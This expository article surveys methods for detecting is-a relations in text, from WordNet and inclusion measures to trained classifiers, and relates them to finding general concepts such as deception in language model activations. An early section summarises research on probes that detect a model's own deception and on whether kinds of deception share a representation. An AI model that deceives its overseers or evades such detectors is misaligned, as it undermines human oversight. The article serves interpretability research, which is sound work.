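# What research on detecting is-a relations in text shows about finding general concepts in language model activations

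## Is-a relations, word vectors and model activations

An is-a relation holds between a specific concept and a more general one that includes it, as in "a dog is an animal" or "a maple is a tree". Linguists call the general term the hypernym and the specific term the hyponym. For more than twenty years, researchers in natural language processing have tried to extract such pairs from text automatically, often using only counts of which words occur near each other. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, now face a similar problem. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and they want to know whether anything in those numbers represents a general concept such as animal, harm or deception.

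A large language model is trained on text about many kinds of deception, including white lies, forged invoices and staged photographs. A white lie is spoken and usually kind, a forged invoice is a document made for money, and a staged photograph may involve no words. The model might have one concept that covers all of these, or several that share an English label. It is hard to find out which, because each text describes a particular deception rather than deception in general.

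Studies differ on whether different kinds of deception share a representation in a model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say a detector would have the easiest task if a single internal feature had to be active whenever the model deceives. But by default they expect lower-level kinds of deception, which are closer to reflex than to a plan for changing someone's beliefs, to use separate mechanisms. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding by Natarajan and colleagues that types of deception can have different representations, though some overlap heavily. *Rift* (2026) instead reports a largely shared geometry. A classifier trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Classifiers also transferred between model families,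 though a control for length gave mixed results there. The language result doesn't show what a white lie and a forged invoice have in common, because a lie in German can be the same kind of lie as one in English. All this work is about deception by the model itself, not about how a model represents deception it reads about.

### Kinds, instances and parts

Hypernymy is asymmetric. For example, a dog is a kind of animal, but an animal is not a kind of dog. It is also transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, a maple is a plant. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) count x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". On their account, a hyponym inherits every feature of its hypernym and adds at least one. A maple has the features of a tree, plus its hard wood, leaf shape and sap used for syrup. Concepts under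 the same parent, such as dog and cat, are called siblings, or co-hyponyms in the older literature.

English also uses "is" to say that an individual belongs to a class. Tokyo is a city, but it is not a kind of city. Miller and Hristea (2006), in *WordNet Nouns*, show that confusing the two relations leads to invalid inferences. Women are numerous and Rosa Parks is a woman, but "Rosa Parks is numerous" makes no sense. In the deception case, white lies are a subclass of deception, while a single forged invoice is an instance. The texts a researcher collects are instances, so the researcher has to decide which classes they represent.

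Like is-a relations, part-whole relations run one way and form hierarchies, but a wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car. Part-whole relations are also less reliably transitive. Miller and colleagues repeat an example from the linguist John Lyons, in which a door has a handle and a house has a door, but it sounds odd to say the house has a handle. Parts do pass down an is-a chain. Birds have beaks, so a canary has a beak. This makes it easy to attach a part too high in the hierarchy. If wheels are attached to "vehicle", for example, sleds wrongly inherit them.

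### WordNet as an answer key

Testing a method for finding is-a pairs requires a list of true ones, usually WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of synonyms that together identify one word sense. For example, {board, plank} is one synset and {board, committee} is another. Labelled pointers connect the synsets, and for nouns the hypernym pointers form chains from specific to general, such as canary, finch, passerine, bird, vertebrate, animal. In the paper *WordNet*, Miller (1995) reports that the database held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses.

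WordNet has several weaknesses as an answer key. It links word senses, but a corpus contains words, and about 17 percent of the words in the 1995 version had more than one sense. It also reflects decisions by lexicographers that may not match ordinary usage. WordNet places cat above both big cat and house cat, although most people who say "cat" mean the pet. A Shetland pony is at the bottom of an eleven-level chain made up mostly of technical terms like "odd-toed ungulate". WordNet links robin and ostrich to bird in the same way, though people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is. A piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture, so the hierarchy is not a strict tree.

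Before version 2.1, WordNet used the same pointer for subclasses ("a peach is a drupe") and instances ("Berlin is a city"). Test sets built from those releases may therefore mix the two. Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and tagged 7,671 as instances. They disagreed about the Bible, which Hristea considered an instance, like other sacred texts, and Miller considered a class because it has many versions.

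Abstract concepts are harder still, because their instances can be scattered across the hierarchy. WordNet's original noun files had 25 separate starting points, including {communication}, {artifact} and {act}. A white lie is a communication, a forged invoice is an artifact, and staging a photograph is an act, so these three examples of deception had no common hypernym. Version 2.1 joined everything under a single top node, "entity", which is too general to separate deception from anything else. A researcher who wants to test for a concept of deception will probably have to decide for themselves which examples count in some cases.

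### Word vectors

Linguists in the 1950s proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the simplest way to use it, which is to count how often other words appear within four places on either side of each word. In their Wikipedia counts, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. "Strawberry" occurs near "pie" 60 times and never near "computer", while "digital" occurs near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a vector, and the usual way to compare two vectors is by the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts ranges from 0 to 1. For the six columns of counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, the cosine is about 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and about 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital".

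Raw counts favour common words, since nearly everything occurs near "the". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It measures, in the words of Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, how often two words co-occur "relative to if they were independent":

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ count(x, y) × N / (count(x) × count(y)) ]

Here N is the total number of word-context pairs. Suppose N is 1,000,000, and "dog" accounts for 1,000 pairs, "leash" for 200 and "the" for 60,000. If "dog" and "the" occur together 60 times, as chance predicts, the PMI is 0. If "dog" and "leash" occur together 50 times, that count is smaller but far more informative, because chance predicts only 0.2. The ratio is 250 and the PMI is about 8. Negative values are unreliable because they depend on rare events, so researchers commonly set them to zero.

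A learned embedding replaces the long row of counts with a short vector, typically of a few hundred numbers. A training procedure such as word2vec adjusts those numbers until a word's vector predicts the words around it well. Similar words still end up close together, but a column no longer stands for a word such as "pie" or anything else a reader could check. Every word form still has just one vector, so the rodent and the computer device share the vector for "mouse".

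### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. It depends on the preceding text, so "mouse" produces a different activation after a description of a barn than after a description of a desk.

To choose the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final-layer activation with the unembedding vector of each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Tokens with higher totals are more probable. Unembedding vectors resemble older word embeddings in that each token has one vector, whatever the context.

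A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Here they also use an inner product, between the direction and an activation, and treat a large value as a sign that the concept is present. A direction for deception would ideally give high values on both a white lie and a forged invoice, and low values on an honest receipt.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as honest or deceptive. The weights of a linear probe give a direction in activation space. If the probe predicts the label well, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use it.

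Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. Researchers add or subtract the direction during a run and see whether the output changes. The results may not match those of probing, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports such a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need the labels that probes require in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires. A feature named "deception" may not fire on every instance of deception. One way this happens is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific one covers.

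### Related, more general, or included

Hypernymy research has often conflated questions that need different evidence. One is whether two concepts are related at all. Cosine similarity suits that question, but because it is symmetric, it cannot show that animal is more general than dog. Two concepts can also be related without either being a kind of the other. Jurafsky and Martin point out that coffee and cup share practically no features but are related because people drink coffee out of cups. Cherry and strawberry are close because both are kinds of fruit.

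Two concepts can differ in generality without having an is-a relation. For example, "animal" is more general than "screwdriver", but a screwdriver is not an animal. A measure of breadth, such as the variety of contexts in which a word appears, may therefore identify the more general word without any information about how the two are related.

Determining whether one concept is a kind of another is harder than determining whether the two are related or which is more general, and answering both of those questions is not enough to settle it. For example, "animal" is related to "leash" and more general than it, but a leash is not an animal. The same problem applies to model activations. A direction for fraud may lie close to a direction for deception, which shows that the two are related, and the deception direction may respond to a wider range of texts, which suggests that it is more general.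 Even together, these results do not show that the model treats fraud as a kind of deception.

A method can pass some tests without detecting is-a relations. If the false pairs are made of random words, the method only has to detect that the words in the true pairs are related. If every pair is a true is-a pair and the task is to identify the hypernym, the method only has to judge which term is more general.

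### Inclusion of cases and inclusion of attributes

Since one concept falls inside the other, a natural approach is to measure inclusion. Two kinds of thing can be included, and they run in opposite directions, as a small table shows.

| | eats | moves | has lungs | has fur | has feathers | has gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| sparrow | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
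| trout | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

In this table, "animal" covers all three rows, which share two attributes, eating and moving. "Animal with lungs" covers dog and sparrow, which share three attributes, and "dog" covers one row, which has four. More specific concepts here cover fewer cases and have more attributes. Every case of "dog" is also a case of "animal" and has all the attributes that animals share.

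Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, builds on this duality. It defines a concept as a set of objects paired with the set of all attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis* (2011) places one concept under another when its objects are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, when its attributes are a superset. *From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) recovers a table of objects and their attributes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. It does this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each attribute for each object in a sentence pattern.

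Applying one formula to both kinds of set can reverse the is-a relation. The score for "X in Y" is the share of X's members that also belong to Y, and the higher score marks X as the more specific term. When the sets contain cases, "dog in animal" scores 1 and "animal in dog" scores 1/3, so the rule correctly marks dog as the specific term. When they contain attributes, "dog in animal" scores 1/2 and "animal in dog" scores 1, so the rule wrongly makes animal a kind of dog.

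Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, avoids the trap by fixing the dimensions first. He finds a direction for each attribute, such as "can fly", from examples with and without it, and gives every concept a profile of its average inner products with those directions. To score whether A falls under B, he weights each attribute by how strongly B expresses it and asks how far A expresses it too:

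Inclusion(A under B) = Σ φ(B's value) × σ(A's value) / Σ φ(B's value)

The sums run over the attributes. The function φ turns B's values into positive weights, and σ maps A's values to between 0 and 1. The score reached an F1, which combines precision and recall, of 77.1 out of 100 against WordNet's animal hierarchy on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 66.7 for a baseline without the fitted attribute directions. On the same model, F1 was 68.3 for events and 69.6 for cognition. Deception is closer to those two domains than to animals, though larger models improved most in those domains. GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the labels, so the test depends partly on how one language model describes animals.

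In other representations, the dimensions are not guaranteed to be cases or attributes. The distributional inclusion hypothesis expects the characteristic contexts of "dog" to recur with "animal", which treats contexts like cases, although a context word such as "barks" looks more like an attribute. SAE output can be read both ways if it is arranged as a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature. Each column shows the texts on which one feature fires. These texts are cases, so a deception feature should fire wherever a forgery feature does. Each row shows the features active on one text. If these features mark properties, they are attributes, so a text about a forged invoice should have all the features common to deceptions and others besides. The raw coordinates of an activation can't be treated as either cases or attributes until someone shows what they measure. Researchers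 must establish which kind of dimension they have before applying an inclusion score to activations, because this determines which of the two concepts the score identifies as the general one.

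## Inclusion and generality measures computed from word counts, 2003–2014

Early methods for finding is-a pairs searched for sentences that state the relation, rather than comparing sets of contexts. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, gives an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". Someone who has never heard of a Bambara ndang learns from this that it is a kind of bow lute, and a program can reach the same conclusion by matching "such as". Hearst listed six patterns: "X such as Y", "such X as Y", "Y or other X", "Y and other X", "X including Y" and "X, especially Y". She noticed the first few while reading. To find more, she took a known pair, such as England and country, and looked at how sentences joined the two. The same procedure worked poorly for part-whole relations, because the wording that joins a part to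 its whole also expresses other relations.

One sentence can establish a pair this way, but such sentences are rare. In 8.6 million words of encyclopedia text, Hearst found 7,067 sentences containing "such as". Only 152 relations met her requirement that both terms be nouns without modifiers, and 20 million words of the *New York Times* yielded 46. Some were wrong or true only in one passage, like king as a kind of institution and aircraft as a kind of target. Most true pairs never appear in one of these patterns in a given corpus. Context counts avoid this problem because "dog" and "animal" can each collect contexts in separate sentences, and a program can then compare the two lists.

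### The distributional inclusion hypothesis

Cosine similarity can show that two words' contexts are alike, but not which word is more general. Weeds and Weir (2003), in *A General Framework for Distributional Similarity*, compared words in each direction by adapting precision and recall from document search. If the contexts of "dog" are the target and the contexts of "animal" are the search results, precision is the share of "animal" contexts that also occur with "dog", and recall is the share of "dog" contexts that also occur with "animal", so swapping the words swaps the two scores.

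A year later, Weeds, Weir and McCarthy, in *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity*, connected this to hypernymy. They reasoned that people can generally use "animal" wherever they can use "dog", and elsewhere too, so the contexts of "animal" should cover those of "dog" better than vice versa.

*The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment* (Geffet and Dagan, 2005) turned this reasoning into two claims. If a specific term entails a general one, all the characteristic contexts of the specific term should also occur with the general one. Conversely, if they all do, the entailment probably holds. Researchers now usually call this the distributional inclusion hypothesis. Geffet and Dagan stated it for word senses rather than words, and they required grammatical contexts, such as being the object of a particular verb, rather than just nearby words. The specific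 term's contexts only had to occur with the general term somewhere, not be typical of it.

Geffet and Dagan tested the claims on about 200 pairs of nouns with similar contexts, counting each pair once in each direction. Human judges had already marked in which pairs one noun entailed the other. For each noun, Geffet and Dagan kept the 100 most characteristic contexts in an 18-million-word sample of Reuters news. A context can be missing from a sample that size by accident, so they also searched the web for up to 20 of the missing contexts in each direction and parsed the results to check the grammar. The web supplied over 90 percent of the contexts that the news sample lacked. When they searched without the grammatical check, almost every word turned up with every context of its partner, whether or not the combination made sense.

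Of the 113 ordered pairs in which the first word entailed the second, 97 (86 percent) passed the inclusion test. Fourteen of the 16 failures occurred because the specific word had a second sense. For example, a capital is a town, but "capital flow" is about money. The converse held less often, as only 97 of the 139 ordered pairs that passed the test (70 percent) were entailing pairs. "Valley" passed as a specific term for "town" because contexts like "eastern valley" and "industry of the valley" suit almost any place. "Violence" passed as a specific term for "element" because "element" is vague enough to occur with nearly anything.

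Once senses are separated, inclusion looks close to necessary for entailment, but not sufficient. Passing the inclusion test was still informative, since only 28 percent of all ordered pairs were entailments. But every pair consisted of words with similar contexts, so the results don't show how often unrelated words would pass. Entailment here was also broader than hypernymy, covering synonyms such as company and firm, and some part-whole pairs such as company and division.

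### Measuring the degree of inclusion

A yes-or-no test fails if a single context is missing, and no ordinary corpus is large enough to rule out accidental gaps. Researchers therefore preferred scores that measure how much of one word's context set lies inside another's. These invented counts show how the main ones work:

| | eat | run | bark | fly | pet | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
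| animal | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

In the formulas below, u is the candidate hyponym, v is the candidate hypernym, and u(c) and v(c) are their weights for context c. The weights here are raw counts, though researchers often used PMI instead. Weeds precision, the simplest of the measures, is the share of u's weight that falls on contexts it has in common with v:

WeedsPrec(u → v) = Σ u(c) over shared contexts / Σ u(c) over all contexts

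Every context of "dog" also occurs with "animal", so the score from "dog" to "animal" is 16/16, or 1.00. "Animal" occurs with "fly" and "dog" does not, so the score in the other direction is 15/18, or 0.83. Weighting makes incidental contexts count less than characteristic ones, but the score uses only u's weights. "Animal" occurs with "bark" only once, but that is enough for all five occurrences of "dog" with "bark" to count as included.

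Daoud Clarke's measure from 2009, ClarkeDE, gives credit only up to the weight that the general word itself has. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, give it as:

ClarkeDE(u → v) = Σ min(u(c), v(c)) / Σ u(c)

The smaller count in each column is 4, 3, 1, 0 and 2, respectively, which add up to 10. Dividing by the two totals gives 10/16, or 0.63, from dog to animal, and 10/18, or 0.56, from animal to dog.

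Kotlerman, Dagan and colleagues (2009), in *Directional Distributional Similarity for Lexical Expansion*, used ranks instead of comparing weights directly. They wanted a shared context to count for more if it was important to both words. Their measure, APinc, adapts average precision, a standard score for lists of search results. It works as follows:

1. Rank u's contexts from strongest to weakest.
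2. At each rank r, compute P(r), the share of u's contexts down to that rank that also occur with v.
3. Give the context at that rank a relevance of 1 − (its rank for v) / (number of v's contexts + 1), or 0 if it does not occur with v.
4. Multiply P(r) by the relevance, add up the products, and divide by the number of u's contexts.

From "dog" to "animal", P(r) is 1 at every rank because all four of the contexts for "dog" also occur with "animal". Their relevance is 0.83 for "eat", 0.67 for "run", 0.33 for "pet" and 0.17 for "bark", so APinc is their mean, 0.50. "Bark" contributes little because it is the weakest context for "animal", although it is the strongest for "dog". From "animal" to "dog", APinc is about 0.34.

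Kotlerman and colleagues also had to deal with rare words. Suppose "gerbil" appears in the corpus once, with "eat". Its Weeds precision towards "dog" is then 1.00, because its only context is shared, and the formula makes a gerbil a kind of dog. To correct for this, they combined APinc with Lin similarity, a symmetric measure that gives the share of the two words' combined weight that falls on shared contexts:

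balAPinc(u → v) = √[ Lin(u, v) × APinc(u → v) ]

Lin similarity is 5/17, or 0.29, for gerbil and dog, and 31/34, or 0.91, for dog and animal, so the correction lowers the gerbil's score a great deal and the dog's very little. In a test of finding sentences that mention events such as arrests and births, Weeds precision did worse than Lin similarity alone, a combination of the two did much better than either, and balAPinc did best. For "arrest", Lin similarity gave "charge" and "convict", which describe other stages of a criminal case, while balAPinc gave "apprehend" and "round up".

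Synonyms are a problem for all the measures so far. "Elevator" and "lift" share most of their contexts, so each includes the other and the pair scores highly in both directions. Lenci and Benotto (2012), in *Identifying hypernyms in distributional semantic spaces*, introduced invCL, which requires inclusion one way and a lack of inclusion the other way:

invCL(u → v) = √[ ClarkeDE(u → v) × (1 − ClarkeDE(v → u)) ]

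For two perfect synonyms with equal counts, the second factor is 0 and so is the score. For dog and animal, invCL is 0.53 in the correct direction and 0.46 in the other. That is a narrow margin for such a clear case, and most of the trouble comes from one context, as the scores without "bark" show:

| Measure | dog → animal | animal → dog | dog → animal, no "bark" | animal → dog, no "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
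| Weeds precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| ClarkeDE | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| balAPinc | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| invCL | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The counts for "dog" total 16, and under ClarkeDE 10 of these are included in "animal". Four of the other 6 come from the barking column, so the context most characteristic of dogs in the table is also the one that most lowers their inclusion score. Removing that column widens the gap between the two invCL scores from 0.07 to 0.31.

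### Generality without inclusion

Santus, Lenci and colleagues took a different approach in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (2014). They assumed that general words occur in less informative contexts than specific words do. "Bark" is informative because it occurs with few nouns, whereas "eat" occurs with many. Entropy measures this spread:

H(c) = −Σ p(w | c) × log₂ p(w | c)

The sum runs over the words w that occur with context c. A context that occurs equally often with two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that occurs equally often with 64 words has an entropy of 6 bits. To score a word x, Santus and colleagues took the contexts most strongly associated with it, often 50 or 100 of them in later tests, and found their median entropy, E(x). Their measure, SLQS, compares two words:

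SLQS(x → y) = 1 − E(x)/E(y)

If the median is 4 bits for "dog" and 5 bits for "animal", SLQS is 0.20 from dog to animal and −0.25 from animal to dog. A positive score marks the second word as more general. "Bark" now helps, because a strong link to such a narrow context lowers the median for "dog".

But SLQS compares only how general two words are. If the median for "screwdriver" is also 4 bits, "screwdriver" and "animal" get the same score as "dog" and "animal". Shwartz and colleagues note the same problem with part-whole pairs such as Mauritius and Africa. SLQS is better suited to finding the more general word in a known is-a pair, or to separating hypernyms from synonyms and antonyms, since neither word in a synonym or antonym pair is more general.

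### Why the inclusion hypothesis fails

People usually choose the most specific word that fits. If a dog barks, the sentence "an animal barks" is also true, but a speaker would normally say it only if they could hear barking and didn't know what was making the noise. That rarely happens, because barking is such good evidence of a dog. Pannitto, Salicchi and Lenci, in *AHyDA*, checked this in ukWaC, a large corpus of British web pages:

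| | total occurrences | with "bark" | with "gallop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 128,765 | 869 | – |
| horse | 90,437 | – | 216 |
| animal | 161,107 | 16 | 7 |

"Animal" is the most frequent of the three nouns, but relative to its frequency, it occurs with "bark" about one-seventieth as often as "dog" does. A larger corpus would not fix this, because the gap comes from how people choose words.

The counts are consistent with the hypothesis as Geffet and Dagan worded it, because 16 occurrences are enough to show that "bark" occurs with "animal". But they contradict the stronger assumption that contexts typical of the hyponym are also typical of the hypernym. ClarkeDE and APinc come close to relying on this assumption, because both lower the score when a context is strong for the hyponym and weak for the hypernym. PMI weighting can introduce the same assumption into Weeds precision. If a context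 occurs with "animal" less often than chance predicts, setting its negative PMI to zero removes it from the list of contexts for "animal".

Pannitto and colleagues tried to repair the measures by matching similar contexts instead of identical ones. If "gallop" is missing from the contexts of "animal", their method looks for verbs similar to "gallop" that also occur with words similar to "horse". "Run" and "move" qualify because they occur with "lion", while "cycle" does not. The hyponym, "horse", gets credit if "animal" occurs with any of these verbs. This change made siblings easier to separate from hypernyms but did not raise the ranking of the hypernyms.

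Fixed phrases and habitual pairings also distort the contexts of general words. *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors* (Herbelot and Ganesalingam, 2013) started from the expectation that general words would have contexts close to the average for the whole language. "Beverage" covers more drinks than "beer", but writers use it in a narrow range of settings, near "food", "wine", "coffee" and "tea". In the paper's corpus, the strongest context for "jewelry" was "mental", because of an album called *Mental Jewelry*. Removing names would exclude the album title, but a phrase like "army ant" is harder to exclude because it gives real information about ants.

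Quantifiers can reverse which noun's contexts include the other's. Lo, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications*, built small artificial corpora from a hierarchy in which all animals grow, all mammals are furry, dogs bark and bats fly. One corpus describes what some member of a class does. Because dogs bark, this corpus contains "a dog barks", "a mammal barks" and "an animal barks", so general nouns occur in all the contexts of the specific ones. The other corpus describes what every member does. It contains "every dog barks", "every dog is furry" and "every dog grows", but its only sentence with "animal" is "every animal grows", so the contexts of "dog" include those of "animal".

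This is the same reversal as the one between inclusion of cases and inclusion of attributes, because "some" sentences pool what happens across a class's members and "every" sentences record only what all the members share. Lo and colleagues measured how often a true is-a pair scored above a false one, where chance is 0.5. On the "some" corpora, Weeds precision and invCL were essentially perfect. On "every" corpora built from four hierarchies of 153 nouns each, Weeds precision fell to between 0.56 and 0.68, and invCL fell to between 0.24 and 0.36, well below chance.

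The "some" corpora also needed an artificial restriction. Lo and colleagues left out "a dog grows", although it is true, and used "grows" only with more general nouns. Had they included every true sentence, some hypernyms and hyponyms would have had identical contexts. Real text mixes these cases. Shwartz and colleagues propose a reversed inclusion hypothesis, under which the hypernym's contexts lie inside the hyponym's, because dogs eat and live as animals do, while "the vertebrate barks" is rare. They found that it worked only in some settings.

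Negation and words like "all" cause a related problem. The argument for inclusion assumes that replacing a specific word with its hypernym keeps a sentence true. Kartsaklis and Sadrzadeh (2016), in *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis for Tensor-based Composition*, point out that this holds only in certain contexts, called upward monotone. "A cat is asleep" implies that an animal is asleep, but "all cats are asleep" does not imply that all animals are, and "no cats are asleep" does not imply that no animals are. A program that counts nearby words records "asleep" as a context of "cat" in all three sentences. Lo and colleagues note that negated contexts also carry little information, because almost any verb can complete "a dog does not".

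### The frequency confound

A frequent word has more chances to appear in any given context, so it tends to occur in the contexts of rarer words regardless of its meaning. Suppose "man" has counts of 40, 30, 1, 10 and 5 in the five columns of the dog example. All three measures then score "man" at least as high as "animal" as a more general term for "dog". Weeds precision is 1.00 for both, because every context of "dog" also occurs with each of them. ClarkeDE is 0.75 for "man" and 0.63 for "animal", and invCL is 0.80 for "man" and 0.53 for "animal".

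With raw counts, ClarkeDE and invCL depend on frequency even more directly. ClarkeDE has the same numerator in both directions, so its score is always higher from the word with the smaller total to the word with the larger one. The same is true of invCL. If the shared weight is m and the two totals are a and b, its squared scores are m/a − m²/ab and m/b − m²/ab, which differ only in the first term. For any pair with some overlap, both measures therefore choose the less frequent word as the hyponym. They get dog and animal right because dog's total (16) is smaller than animal's (18). PMI weights weaken the link with frequency, but both measures still always choose the word with the larger total weight as the hypernym. The amount of overlap affects how strong the score is, and so whether the pair looks related, but not which word they choose as the hypernym.

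Weeds and colleagues tested how much inclusion improves on frequency for identifying which word in an is-a pair is more general. They took 2,000 nouns from the British National Corpus and used the verbs that each noun was the object of as its contexts. They found 20,415 is-a pairs among these nouns in WordNet. Comparing precision with recall identified the hypernym in 71 percent of the pairs, while choosing the more frequent word identified it in 70 percent. They also showed that high recall favours frequent words even when the starting noun is rare. On a scale where 1 means that all of a noun's nearest neighbours are frequent words, the neighbours chosen by recall scored 0.98 for rare nouns and 0.99 for common ones.

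Herbelot and Ganesalingam got a similar result with a measure of generality. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to score each word by how far the words around it depart from the average for the language. The hypernym had the lower divergence in 79.4 percent of 1,279 is-a pairs and the higher frequency in 80.8 percent, a difference that was not significant.

A more frequent word is not always more general. In the British National Corpus, "time" is more frequent than "thing" and "man" is more frequent than "part", though Herbelot and Ganesalingam consider "time" and "man" the more precise words. Frequency does well on these tests partly because WordNet pairs often link a common general term to a rarer specific one. Identifying the hypernym with 70 or 80 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a measure unless the measure beats a frequency count on the same pairs. Inclusion scores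 between sparse autoencoder features need a similar comparison with how often each feature fires.

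## Trained classifiers that learned typical category words, 2012–2017

Inclusion measures apply one fixed formula to every pair of words. From 2012, researchers instead trained classifiers on pairs labelled by whether one word is a hypernym of the other, so that the classifiers learned which parts of the word vectors indicate hypernymy. These classifiers often scored far above the inclusion measures, but much of their success came from recognising words like "animal" that are often hypernyms, regardless of the other word in the pair.

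### Joining and subtracting vectors

A classifier takes one list of numbers per example, but a word pair has two vectors. The simplest solution is to join them end to end, so two vectors of 300 numbers become one of 600. In *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012) gave joined vectors to a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between true and false examples.

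"Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics" (2012) trained a classifier on pairs that needed little manual labelling. Every big cat is a cat, so "big cat" and "cat" form a true pair, and the same goes for most adjectives. The paper used 256 suitable adjectives to collect 1,246 true pairs, and shuffled the nouns to make false ones such as "big cat" and "dog". It then tested the classifier on 1,385 true pairs of single nouns from WordNet, such as "pope" and "leader", and on as many false pairs, made by reversing or shuffling the true ones. The classifier did about as well as balAPinc, although its training data contained no pairs of single nouns.

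The shuffling also made "cat" the second word in false pairs about as often as in true ones, so the classifier gained nothing by learning to accept any pair that ended in "cat". Some later training sets lacked this balance.

Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, scaled the two words' vectors to length 1 and subtracted one from the other. The difference shows, for example, in which dimensions "animal" has a higher value than "dog". A classifier trained on these differences therefore resembles an inclusion measure, except that it learns how much each dimension matters. Roller and colleagues also gave it the squared differences, which mainly helped it reject unrelated words.

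Roller and colleagues then used the classifier to improve invCL, an inclusion measure. They translated the classifier's weights back into the original 20,000 context words, kept the 500 that mattered most, and computed invCL on those alone. They tested this on BLESS, which lists hypernyms, siblings, parts and unrelated words for 200 concrete nouns. Mean average precision rose from 0.18 to 0.58 for hypernyms and fell from 0.60 to 0.42 for siblings. Restricting invCL to 500 random context words made almost no difference. They concluded that the distributional inclusion hypothesis holds, but only for relevant contexts.

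The relevant contexts depended heavily on the test set. The nouns in BLESS are animals, plants and artifacts, and 152 of the 250 context words that best characterised hypernyms, including "parasite", "nutrient" and "repair", were typical of one of those groups. Roller and colleagues doubted that these words would indicate hypernymy in general. We can learn little from a list that works for animals and tools about which contexts would show that a white lie is a kind of deception.

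### Mapping hyponyms to hypernyms

In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) found that no single fixed offset leads from every hyponym to its hypernym. In their Chinese embeddings, the offset from "carpenter" to "labourer" was far from the offset from "goldfish" to "fish". Some other relations were already known to have more consistent offsets in learned embeddings. For example, the offset from "man" to "king" is close to the offset from "woman" to "queen".

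They therefore learned a matrix Φ that maps a hyponym's vector x to a point near its hypernym's vector y, by minimising the average squared distance over the training pairs:

‖Φx − y‖²

The offsets from hyponym vectors to hypernym vectors, y − x, formed separate groups, such as one for animals and another for occupations, so a single matrix did not suffice either. Fu and colleagues clustered the training pairs by offset and learned a matrix for each cluster. To judge a new pair, they found the cluster closest to its offset, applied that cluster's matrix to the candidate hyponym's vector, and accepted the pair if the result was close enough to the candidate hypernym's vector. In these embeddings, the step from a concept to its parent varied with the subject matter, so a step learned from animals may not carry over to acts or documents.

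### Lexical memorisation

The same general words recur in lists of is-a pairs. In the main part of BLESS that Shwartz and colleagues used, 1,185 is-a pairs had only 129 different hypernyms, or about nine pairs for each. If dog, cat and cow are all paired with "animal" in the training data, a classifier can correctly label "horse" and "animal" as an is-a pair without using any information about horses. Levy, Remus and colleagues called this lexical memorisation in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015).

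Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014) had already encountered this effect in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*. Their SVMs identified hypernyms in a set built from BLESS with more than 95 percent accuracy. They then replaced every word's vector with 1,000 random numbers. The numbers carried no information about meaning, but each word kept the same ones throughout, so the classifiers could still tell words apart. Accuracy did not change significantly, which showed that the classifiers had been learning which words appeared in which pairs.

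The remedy is a lexical split, in which no word in the test set appears in the training set. When Weeds and colleagues removed every training pair that contained a test word, the random vectors fell to 52 percent or less, close to guessing. The real vectors also lost much of their accuracy, as did those of Roller and colleagues:

| Classifier on BLESS | Words shared between training and test | Lexical split |
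|---|---|---|
| Weeds and colleagues, best SVM | over 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Roller and colleagues, joined vectors | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Roller and colleagues, differences and their squares | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Weeds and colleagues asked whether a pair of words was an is-a pair, while Roller and colleagues asked which of four relations it had. But even within the second study, the ranking of the methods depended on how the data was split. Joined vectors looked better when words could appear in both the training and test sets, and vector differences were better when they could not.

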